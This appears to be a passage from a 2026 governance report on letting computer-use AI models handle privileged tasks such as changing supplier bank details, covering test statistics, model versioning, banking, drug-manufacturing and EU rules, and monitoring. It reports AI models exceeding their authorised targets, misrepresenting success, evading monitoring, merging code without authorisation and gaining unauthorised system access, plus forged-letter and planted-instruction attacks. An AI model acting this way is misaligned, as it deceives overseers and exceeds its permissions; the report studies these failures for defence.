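The formula requires independent cases. In Artificial Analysis's tests of four models, items that a model got wrong on every attempt accounted for between 29 and 54 percent of its losses. Running 30 requests 100 times each therefore counts as fewer than 3,000 cases. If the model's errors depend entirely on the request, it counts as only 30, and the bound is about 10 percent. Repeated runs are still useful for showing how much a model's answers vary on the same case. In Jing's experiment, the answers often varied.

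The test also needs a reliable way to tell correct results from incorrect ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3 percent of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 percent of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the checking software rejected the result. In another 4.7 percent, the task itself was broken, as when one asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

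WorkArena, the benchmark closest to the supplier case, did best. It checks the records and fields in ServiceNow after the run, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict among the 24 runs it recorded as failures. By the formula above, 24 cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 12 percent. The study didn't examine recorded successes, and for an acceptance test a false pass is worse than a false failure. If the checker detects only a fraction s of the model's errors, the bound becomes 3/(sn). With s = 0.8 and 3,000 clean cases, it rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent, or from 20 wrong cases a year to 25. The checker should compare the saved database record with the known answer, because the model's own report will usually indicate success.

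The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the accounting server is slow in 2 percent of cases, mostly at month-end, and the company tests in a quiet week. The test then provides no evidence about 400 cases a year. In the RealGUINoise tests, delays and interruptions reduced success by 35.3 percent, more than any other kind of disturbance, so the test set should include slow screens. It should also include locked records, bad scans and suppliers with similar names.

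The bound doesn't cover hostile input either, because attackers don't choose cases at random. If one layout of forged letter deceives the model, a fraudster can use it every time, and the failure rate on those letters may be close to 100 percent even if the model made no errors in 3,000 tests on genuine requests. The company needs a separate test set of forged requests, and someone to revise them after seeing how the model responds.

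### Pinning, replacing and retiring a model

Pinning means the company requests one fixed model version and keeps using it until someone approves another. The contract should state whether the model name in the company's requests refers to a fixed version or to whatever the provider currently offers under that name, and how much notice the company will get before the provider withdraws the version. The provider may still change its safeguards while the model is pinned.

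New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June 2026, and Fable 5.2 replaced 5.1 as the newest version on 9 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, promises better computer use at lower cost, which will lead many customers to switch. The computing for a full test isn't very expensive. In tests by Artificial Analysis, an attempt cost 17 cents with GPT-6.1 Terra and $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5, so 3,000 similar attempts would cost about $510 and $8,700 respectively. Preparing 3,000 cases with known answers probably costs more, though the company can reuse many of them as long as nobody has adjusted the instructions to fit them.

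Replacing a model often changes several things at once. OpenAI has deprecated its `computer-use-preview` tool and tells developers to keep it only for older integrations. Developers who follow the migration guide replace the model, the tool's name and the format of one action per turn, so a company whose harness asks for confirmation only between turns must also move that check. The guide gives no date when the old tool will stop working.

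Instructions may have to change with the model too. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes advice that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable, and that users should consider removing some of them. Removing hints such as "scroll down to find the Save button" is sensible. But the same file may contain "never open another supplier's record", and someone tidying it up could delete that line. The company should keep working hints and restrictions in separate files, and enforce the restrictions outside the model wherever it can.

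Companies also have good reasons not to keep an old version for too long. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the vendor's own figures from one test, but a company that kept the older model only because it had already tested that version would also keep the worse behaviour.

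Before switching versions, the company can run both on the same old requests in a copy of the accounting system and compare the saved records field by field, as a substitute for reading the difference between them. If 2,988 of 3,000 records agree, a person can look at the other twelve and decide which version was right. This finds changes in what the models enter but not errors that both versions share, so the company still has to compare the records with the known answers.

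A company also needs a fallback plan, because a provider can withdraw a model at short notice. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. The company can keep a second, tested model ready, or keep enough clerks who know how to enter the changes themselves. A company with neither is likely to rush an untested model into the process, which would be the worst response.

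### Which changes need a full retest?

Testing 3,000 cases after every small change would be impractical, and staff would soon find ways to avoid it. The amount of testing should depend on whether the change can affect a privileged path and whether someone can read exactly what changed.

| Response | Changes | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | A new model version; a new harness or action format; new instructions for bank details or payments; a new or altered field on those forms; wider permissions | Holds the change and runs the whole test set, including slow screens and forged requests |
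| Sample | A new screen resolution; a layout change that leaves fields and options as they were; narrower permissions; new approved notes in memory | Holds the change and runs about 300 varied cases |
| Notice | A change to an application the model cannot reach; new instructions for a task that has no access to a privileged path | Records the change and its date |

Narrowing the model's permissions needs to be tested on a sample because the model may try another route when its usual one fails. A sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one error if the change has raised the failure rate to 1 percent. If an error appears, or if nobody can explain exactly what changed, the company should run the full test. Legal rules on validated systems, in drug manufacturing and other industries, may require more than this table does.

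The table doesn't work for changes that the company can't hold back, such as new provider safeguards or an overnight update to a web application. For these, the company can run a fixed set of cases in a test copy every morning before the model starts on real ones. A set of thirty has about a 96 percent chance of revealing a change that makes 10 percent of cases fail, but only a 26 percent chance of revealing one that makes 1 percent fail. To catch the rarer failures, the company depends on the comparison of the form with its approved list, on clerk B, and on the final check of the account number before the money leaves.

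## What do regulators and official standards require today?

Binding rules generally require regulated organisations to show who acted, who approved, what changed and where the record is. Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules before computer-use models existed, and usually assumed that the actor would be a person or a program with fixed steps. The few official texts that mention AI agents either exclude them or are not binding.

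### US banking

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition includes a credit-scoring formula but not a workflow engine, because the agencies exclude software that only follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers neither the workflow engine nor the computer-use model in a bank's accounts department.

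Under the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that AI agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poorly managed model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

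The enforceable duties are in older standards that do not mention AI agents. The agencies' safety-and-soundness standards require clear lines of authority and adequate procedures to safeguard assets, which would cover a bank's payments to its own suppliers. Their information-security standards are more specific. A bank must consider dual control, segregation of duties, monitoring, procedures for modifying systems, and access controls that admit only authorised individuals, and must adopt those that are appropriate. These standards protect customer information, so they apply more clearly to a model that edits customers' records than to one that edits suppliers' records.

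A bank can still apply principles from SR 26-2. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. One example would be two agents that run on the same underlying model, where one prepares payments and the other approves them. The guidance also covers vendors' products, which banks should validate and monitor even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

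The agencies have promised to ask the industry about AI agents through a request for information, which would only collect comments. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they planned to issue it "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described it as planned on 9 July, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since.

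Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US regulators also ask whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

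State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. State attorneys general want Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). A bank that gives a model access to payments should therefore expect questions about it, even though no federal text specifies the answers.

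### Electronic records and signatures in medicines

Drug manufacturers face the most detailed rules on identity. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 has applied since 1997 to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. Each electronic signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may use it. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

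A signature that doesn't rely on biometrics needs two components, such as a user ID and a password. The first signing in a continuous session requires both, and each later signing requires at least one component that only the signer can use. If a quality reviewer signs one batch record and leaves the session open, a model that takes over the session would need the reviewer's password to sign the next record. A harness could store the password and type it in, but the reviewer, who owns the signature, would not have signed.

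Part 11 also requires controls under which at least two people would have to collude to use someone else's signature. Letting a single administrator make an agent sign with stored credentials would defeat that requirement. On a cautious reading, a model may prepare a record but a person has to sign it.

Part 11 requires records to have time-stamped audit trails that capture operators' entries and preserve earlier values. It also requires checks on users' authority, checks that enforce the order of steps, and change control over system documentation. Since 2003, the FDA has said it will use discretion in enforcing some provisions, including those on audit trails and validation, but it still enforces the access and signature rules.

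The US FDA's manufacturing rules require one person to add each component to a batch and a second person to verify it. Automated equipment may replace the person who adds the component, but a person must still verify the addition, and the company must routinely check the equipment. The rules don't state whether a language model could count as automated equipment.

These rules don't mention AI agents, but the FDA already applies them to AI. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, reports that the letter had a separate subsection on AI but cited an existing rule on the quality unit's duties.

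The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use to assess manufacturers. Under the 2011 version, systems should record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data, and when. Changes to a system must follow a defined procedure. If someone enters critical data by hand, a second operator or "validated electronic means" should check its accuracy. A revised draft strengthens the requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures, security and supplier oversight, according to a summary by GMP Publishing.

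### The dispute over draft Annex 22

The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, would add rules for AI models in critical GMP applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other applications, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

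Drapeau points out that the draft doesn't contain the word "agent". Its categories still cover computer-use models, because these are generative and can take different routes through the same task. If such a model typed a laboratory result into a batch record, it would directly affect data integrity, so the draft would bar that use. Entering a supplier's bank details at the same company isn't a GMP task. However, if the record also shows whether the supplier is an approved source of an active ingredient, a model with general editing rights could change that field too.

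The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. According to notes of a February meeting published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), the draft drew about 1,300 comments, and industry associations asked for a route that would allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. On the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, it asked experts whether guardrails can reliably prevent or contain fabricated data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

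The best argument for the bar is that a manufacturer tests a system so that it can rely on the same system later, but a provider can change the model on its own schedule. Drapeau notes that this makes it hard to meet the draft's requirement to detect unauthorised changes. The draft also requires test data that nobody used in training, and a manufacturer can't prove this for a model trained on much of the web.

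Other controls in the draft also fit language models poorly. It calls for manufacturers to record which features of the input led to a decision, but a language model's explanation of its answer is only more generated text. It also suggests marking results as "undecided" when the model's confidence is low. Drapeau objects that a generative model can assign a high probability to a false sentence, so its scores don't reliably show when it is wrong.

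The case against the bar is that drug manufacturers already use procedures, training, acceptance limits and monitoring to manage variation in biological tests and in people's work. Drapeau compares AI-assisted work with a media fill, in which operators run a sterile process with a growth medium in place of the drug to test the room, equipment and operators together. He would likewise qualify one person to use one version of a system for one defined task, and reassess the combination whenever any part changes. The ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asks the drafters in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* to clarify that ordinary quality risk management applies to AI.

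The draft contains a version of this compromise for models that advise a human operator. If the manufacturer tests the model less, it must describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. The manufacturer may also have to check every output. These clauses apply only to models the draft permits, but a risk-based route for language models would probably build on them.

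*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case in which such review failed. A drug company used an AI tool to propose a risk class for each deviation from production procedure. Each proposal looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. A later comparison by site showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. It scored events low when it didn't find words such as "sterile", and some of those events should have been rated high-risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

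Repeatability seems to be the weakest reason for the bar. Even a perfectly repeatable computer-use model would rarely receive the same screenshot twice, because the clock or the length of a queue would have changed. The problems with provider changes and test data are more serious, and a human reviewer doesn't solve them.

A risk-based approach is easier to defend where something more reliable than a busy reviewer can check the result. If a model copies a laboratory value into a batch record, ordinary software can compare the two values. If it judges whether a deviation endangers patients, software can't check the answer that way, and the draft's prohibition makes more sense. A rule based on this distinction would allow more uses than the draft does, but fewer than industry wants.

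Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's column appeared. In February, EMA had expected the final version to come out by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a more modest target of giving the Commission final texts of Annex 22, Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation in the fourth quarter, and the Commission would still have to adopt them. Until it does, the 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force and the bar on language models is only a proposal, though a company that ignores it may have to remove a model from a validated process within months.

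### Financial reporting and securities

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to U.S. and foreign companies with securities registered in the United States. Each company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its financial reports, and management must assess the controls behind those reports every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

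An older law, from 1977, comes closer to the supplier case. It requires listed companies to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that staff carry out transactions and access assets only with management's authorisation. In October 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an investigation into nine listed companies that had together lost nearly 100 million dollars to forged emails. Some fraudsters posed as suppliers and got the companies to send payments to new bank accounts. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned companies to consider such fraud when designing these controls.

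Neither law requires separate logins or two approvers. Companies usually assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. Under that framework, management should separate incompatible duties, or choose alternative controls where separation isn't practical. A company could argue that fixed software that compares account numbers is such a control, but it would have to show that the software works.

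The audit standards treat automated controls more favourably than manual ones. Under AS 2201, the main US standard for auditing internal controls, an auditor may test an automated control once and rely on that result in later years. The auditor must confirm that the control hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The engine's 10,000-euro limit suits this method because the engine applies it to every payment in the same way.

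A computer-use model is less predictable than the engine, so an auditor will probably test a sample of its cases, as with a control that people perform. Under the standard, the auditor also considers whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. For clerk B, the company can show this with her role and training. It is unclear what the equivalent evidence would be for a model that approves payments. The company can avoid needing that evidence by having the model prepare entries while clerk B and the engine perform the controls.

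FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, also requires its member brokers to supervise their business under written procedures, and generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities. SEC rules allow brokers to keep electronic records with a time-stamped audit trail of changes and deletions, including, where applicable, the identity of the person who made them.

FINRA is one of the few regulators to discuss AI agents directly. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and take steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, decide where a person must be involved, track agents' actions, and restrict what they can do. The report shows how FINRA's existing supervision rules are likely to apply to agents, but it creates no new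 duties.

### The EU's AI Act and DORA

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. Its main duties on oversight and logs apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The systems must also record events automatically. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment.

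Duties under the EU AI Act depend mostly on a system's purpose. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not entering supplier data or paying invoices. A bank could therefore use the same computer-use model for one task that falls under the high-risk duties and another that doesn't. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit assessment until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery until 2 August 2028.

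The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It binds banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU, but not their ordinary commercial customers. DORA doesn't deal with AI agents specifically, yet its technical rules cover most of what a computer-use model needs:

- **Identity:** Firms must limit generic and shared accounts as far as possible and be able to identify users for the actions they perform.
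- **Duties:** Firms must grant access by least privilege and prevent combinations of rights that someone could use to get around controls.
- **Change:** Firms must record, test, assess and approve changes before putting them into use. Those who approve a change must be independent of those who develop and implement it.
- **Records:** Firms must log events such as access and system changes, and protect the logs against tampering.

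DORA also covers outside technology providers, which can include the company that hosts the model. The financial firm remains responsible and must have a written contract with the provider. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also plan how to leave the provider. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the firm would find it hard to meet the rules on change.

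### The NIST controls and agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must select controls from it for their systems, but its use is voluntary for private companies. Its wording suits software better than that of most of the laws. For example, its least-privilege control, AC-6, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users".

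| Subject | Control | What it would mean for the supplier change |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | AC-5 | The organisation documents which duties conflict and sets access rights to match |
| Two approvals | AC-3(2), an optional addition | Two authorised individuals must approve before the system acts |
| Identity and records | AU-3 | The log states what happened, when, where, with what outcome and who or what was involved |
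| Change | CM-3 and CM-4 | People review a change and analyse its impact before approving it |

AC-5 allows an organisation to divide functions among different individuals "or roles". Two agents with different roles could meet that wording even if they run on the same model. A company that wants a human decision on each bank-detail change should also adopt AC-3(2), which refers to individuals.

NIST has also planned overlays for AI systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. The August 2025 plan included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Companies should eventually be able to use these overlays to see which of the catalogue's controls matter most for an agent.

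In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. It proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST took comments until April on how organisations should identify an agent, delegate authority to it and link its actions to a person. The paper comes before the practical guidance that the project would produce, so it contains no requirements for a company to follow or an auditor to test.

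### Which rules apply to the bank-detail change?

The answer depends mostly on what kind of organisation receives the supplier's request.

| Organisation | Main rules for the change and the payment | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Company with securities registered in the US | Sarbanes-Oxley and the 1977 law on internal controls | That management authorised the payment and the controls over supplier payments work |
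| US bank | Safety-and-soundness standards; SR 26-2 excludes the model | That its own risk practices cover the agent |
| Bank or insurer in the EU | DORA | Who acted, who approved the setup, and how it controls the model's provider |
| Drug manufacturer | GMP rules and Part 11, only if the task can affect records they cover | That the model cannot alter or sign those records |
| US federal agency | The SP 800-53 controls it has selected | That it has implemented and assessed them |

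One payment of 48,000 euros would rarely matter to a large listed company's accounts. But the same controls cover all its supplier payments, so an auditor could still treat a weakness in them as serious.

Few of these regimes would apply to an unlisted manufacturer in the euro area, but national bookkeeping rules still would. In Germany, for example, the finance ministry's principles for electronic bookkeeping require traceable changes, access controls and separation of duties. If the supplier works alone, or the request names its bookkeeper, EU data protection law also covers the personal data in the case file and the screenshots.

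Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. This could catch the forged request if the fraudster's account is in a different name. However, a business may opt out of the check when it submits payments in batches. The payer can also continue despite the warning, and a computer-use model making the payment may click through it.

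## What must governance of the model itself cover on a privileged path?

Model governance must cover whether this version of the model may work on a privileged path, and how the company would find out that the model should be removed from it. A privileged path is any sequence of actions that can move money, change access rights, alter validated records or change a production system. The supplier case involves a privileged path because the 48,000 euros will go to whatever account number the model enters.

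Software outside the model should decide whether a particular change is permitted. A commit check behind the supplier form can compare the change with the case, the approval and the current record, without relying on the model's view of the request. In the simulation by Gong and colleagues, the version with checks in the agent's own software layer stopped all 16 attacks that used excessive amounts, wrong assets, expired authority or missing approvals. It let through all 20 that relied on an outdated policy, a planted instruction, a swapped recipient or payment channel, or a reused approval. In 12 of those 20, the original check had worked, but nothing tied its result to the payment that followed.

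Permission checks reveal much less about the model layer, which consists of the trained model, its version, its instructions and its provider's safeguards. The application can refuse when the model tries to create a duplicate supplier record, but the company still needs to know how often the model tries, because it may do the same on a path where no rule blocks it. A permission check also won't catch a false sentence in a summary for clerk B, or a model that sends clerk A half its cases when it could have finished them itself. Gong and colleagues therefore treat a model's fitness for its task as a separate matter that independent people must validate and monitor.

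### A privileged identity, an untrusted proposer or no model at all

NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on accounts used by software, wants companies to govern a computer-use model as a privileged operator. Companies already approve each system administrator's account, review its rights, record its activity and remove it when the person leaves. The model's account would go through the same stages, with credentials that expire after one task. The group also wants prompts, tool calls, approvals and final changes recorded in one audit trail.

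This approach needs few new procedures, but each extra approval can delay legitimate changes, especially at a busy service desk. NHI Management Group acknowledges that its controls tend to break down on old administration consoles without detailed APIs, where companies often need computer use. It also urges caution with shared sessions and screen-scraping. The comparison with a human administrator is also limited, because the model behind account AP-1 may change from one day to the next. The identity record therefore has to name the model version, and a new version should need a new approval.

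Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, and Gong and colleagues would give the model no authority. The model would propose an action, and fixed code outside it would either authorise and execute the action or refuse it. One advantage of this design is that a company can switch model providers without changing who may move money. Surapani and colleagues likewise hold that an agent should not be trusted by default to make decisions, and they place operational responsibility with the organisation that deploys it.

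The drawback is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them correct. Gong and colleagues concede that a policy can be wrong or out of date, and fixed code will then enforce the mistake every time. Cases that the rules don't cover go to people, which may delay the work or let someone bypass the controls. The evidence for this approach is also thin. The simulation didn't include attacks on the registration of agents, the custody of keys or the manual route that staff use when the software is down. Song offers two case studies, one of a small program that contains no language model and one with invented figures.

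A company can also keep models off privileged paths altogether. Draft Annex 22 would do this for critical work in drug manufacturing. Song doesn't go that far, but he expects a company to consider a fixed workflow too, and to choose an agent only if tests show benefits that justify its cost, delay and complexity. In the supplier case, the company could ask suppliers to type their new account numbers into a web form, and ordinary software could copy them into the record. No model could then misread a scanned letter. But some suppliers will keep sending letters, old applications may not accept data from other software, and clerks misread letters too. A ban also wouldn't stop a clerk from connecting a personal agent to a work mailbox.

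None of these positions lets the model give final approval to its own request. They are easy to combine, since an identity shows which agent acted and a commit check limits what it can do. Keeping the model out of clerk B's approval is the better choice, because that step's value comes from an independent phone call. For clerk A's typing, a model with its own account and no authority to commit a change seems good enough, provided it outperforms a web form or an RPA script.

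### What financial firms report in 2026

Official figures on agents are scarce. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that around 75 percent of the firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed use AI, but the findings are from 2024. The authorities planned their next survey for this year, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

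The broadest recent source is CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a University of Cambridge survey in which financial authorities also took part. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising what appears to be the same survey, reports that around 80 percent of financial firms are adopting AI, more than half are experimenting with agents, and about 21 percent have taken agents beyond the pilot stage.

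Consultants and vendors give higher figures for agents, partly because they ask different questions. In a Deloitte survey, 71 percent of financial companies planned to deploy agents within two years, and 23 percent reported a mature model for governing them. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 340 institutions, reported by the vendor Cognetryx, 62 percent were running agents, a figure that includes simple task bots. None of these figures shows how many firms let a computer-use model work on payments or access rights.

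The Bank of England is one example of a cautious approach. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a description of the Bank's own use of AI as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human somewhere in the loop. "Somewhere in the loop" is broad enough to include clerk B approving a payment after reading only the model's summary.

Firms disagree with their own risk departments about how much checking is enough. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes cautious risk functions and traditional model validation as slowing deployment. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, calls for regulators and industry to develop shared, practical guidance on governing agents.

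In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 11 percent of institutions didn't know whether they were running agents. Those institutions have to find any agents they have before they can govern them.

### Register, rules and owner

The register should have one entry for each combination of model version and path, because the company may allow a model to enter bank details but not to change the payment limit. In the design by Gong and colleagues, each agent has a permanent identifier, a declared purpose, a status and a named human owner. Someone can check that the register is complete by comparing it with the accounting application's list of accounts, and disable every automated account that has no entry.

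The entry should link to written rules on what the model may and may not do. Song calls such a document a behaviour contract and keeps it separate from the model's instructions, so that developers can rewrite the instructions without changing the rules. Each rule has a permanent number, which tests and logs can cite. The contract also distinguishes three ways of not finishing a case:

- **Abstain:** The scan is illegible, so the model enters nothing and reports why.
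- **Escalate:** The letter asks for changes to three suppliers, so the model passes the case to clerk A.
- **Clarify:** Two suppliers have the same name, so the model asks which one the request means.

Governance needs a separate rule for failed lookups. In Song's example, a program had to divide a power demand of 600 kilowatts between two data centres, but the record for one centre was missing. The ordinary version treated that centre's capacity as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the corrected version reported that it lacked evidence. A computer-use model could make the same mistake if a supplier's change history fails to load and the model treats it as empty.

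Song also forbids an agent from using another tool or agent to get around a refusal. The company should note beside each rule which software enforces it. If a rule appears only in the model's instructions, the model can break it, so the company should treat it as an open risk.

The owner has to be a person who can stop the model without asking anyone and who answers for the cases it handles. The head of accounts payable fits this better than the developer who built the harness. Song has the business owner approve the rules and an engineer maintain the tests. He also bars software that improves the agent from changing the criteria the company uses to score it. The same should apply to people, so a manager whose bonus depends on the share of automated cases shouldn't be able to relax the stop conditions.

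### Evidence from the provider and from the company's own tests

A company can't measure everything about a model on its own, so it should ask the provider how often the model follows planted instructions and how often it exceeds its limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes evidence from fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. For each result, the company should find out which version the provider tested, whether the production safeguards were on, and whether the model operated software through a screen.

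Providers' results are hard to compare. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that researchers often don't agree on how to characterise a single agent's failures or estimate how often they occur. The results also leave out the company's own circumstances. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is writing about AI companies' use of their own models, but the point also applies to a model used in an accounts department.

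The company's own tests should therefore include tasks the model cannot finish. Testers can lock the supplier's record, withdraw the approval partway through, or make the form time out. The model passes if it stops and reports the problem, and fails if it tries to create a second supplier record, even if the application blocks the attempt.

Song runs each test case several times, usually three to five, and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. For safety rules, every case has to pass. With 20 blocked cases and five runs each, a model that oversteps in 5 percent of runs has a 0.6 percent chance of passing if the runs are independent. A model that oversteps in 1 percent of runs still has a 37 percent chance. The test therefore rejects most models that overstep often, but a pass does not establish that overstepping is rare.

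The company should report results separately for each rule, because an average can hide a serious failure. Song illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that approves product reviews. A new instruction raises the overall pass rate from 91.0 to 93.5 percent, but the agent now publishes 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data. The company should also count cases that the model returns needlessly, because otherwise a model that sends everything back to clerk A would look safest.

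### Monitoring and stop conditions

Some failures will appear only in use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. Some merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. These rates don't carry over to supplier records, but a model that writes "the supplier confirmed by phone" when nobody called would be making much the same kind of false claim.

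*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In one common technique, a model reads another model's actions and reasoning, but both may miss the same forged letter. For a narrow task like the bank-detail change, fixed rules can do much of the monitoring.

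Some events should stop the model at once, including an attempt to open the approval screen or edit a supplier outside the case, a model version that isn't in the register, and a gap in the numbered log. After any of these, the harness ends the run and the identity system disables AP-1 until the owner has looked at the case.

Even a good model makes ordinary mistakes, so the rule for stopping it needs a threshold. Software counts these mistakes by comparing the number Clerk B heard on the phone with the one the model entered. The department handles 20,000 cases a year, or about 80 per working day. Suppose the model normally enters the wrong number in 0.1 percent of cases, and the rule is to stop it after two such errors in one day. The table shows how often the rule would stop the model if the errors were independent.

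| True error rate | Chance of a stop on a given day | Chance of a stop within five working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 19% | 65% |
| 5% | 91% | Almost 100% |

The rule would stop a healthy model less than once a year and would usually catch a rise in the error rate from 1 to 5 percent on the first day. A smaller rise takes longer to detect, so the owner should also check the monthly error rate. A mismatch can also mean that the letter was forged and the model copied it correctly. Someone has to separate forgeries from model errors, because a wave of forgeries calls for a warning to clerk B, and stopping the model wouldn't help.

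### Withdrawal and the provider's contract

To withdraw the model, the company has to disable AP-1, cancel permissions that the model has received but not yet used, return unfinished cases to clerk A, and hold payments to accounts that the model entered since its last known good day. Gong and colleagues recommend defining the manual route before an outage, including who may approve, what evidence they must keep, and how the company later reconciles these cases with its other records. Without such a plan, staff under pressure may invent a route that has no controls.

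The manual route also needs people who can still do the work. If an entry takes six minutes, a clerk can enter 80 cases in an eight-hour day. To keep clerks in practice, the department could have them enter one case in twenty by hand, or about four a day, and switch the model off for a full day every quarter. The hand-entered cases would also show how often people get the number wrong, which would provide a baseline for the model's error rate.

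The contract should require the provider to give notice before changing or withdrawing a version, provide access to logs, and report incidents promptly. It should also require the provider to correct those reports, because a first investigation can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

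These incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards that customers get, and Anthropic notified everyone affected. But a customer who relied on the first announcement would have had incomplete information. A company that keeps its own logs can search them again whenever a provider reports a new kind of failure.

A small company may not be able to negotiate any of these terms. The Bank of England's summary includes a proposal for minimum standards for outside AI providers, which would help. Until such standards exist, a company that can't get notice of changes should rely on its daily test set and a second approved model, or keep the model off the privileged path.

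### The file for the bank-detail change

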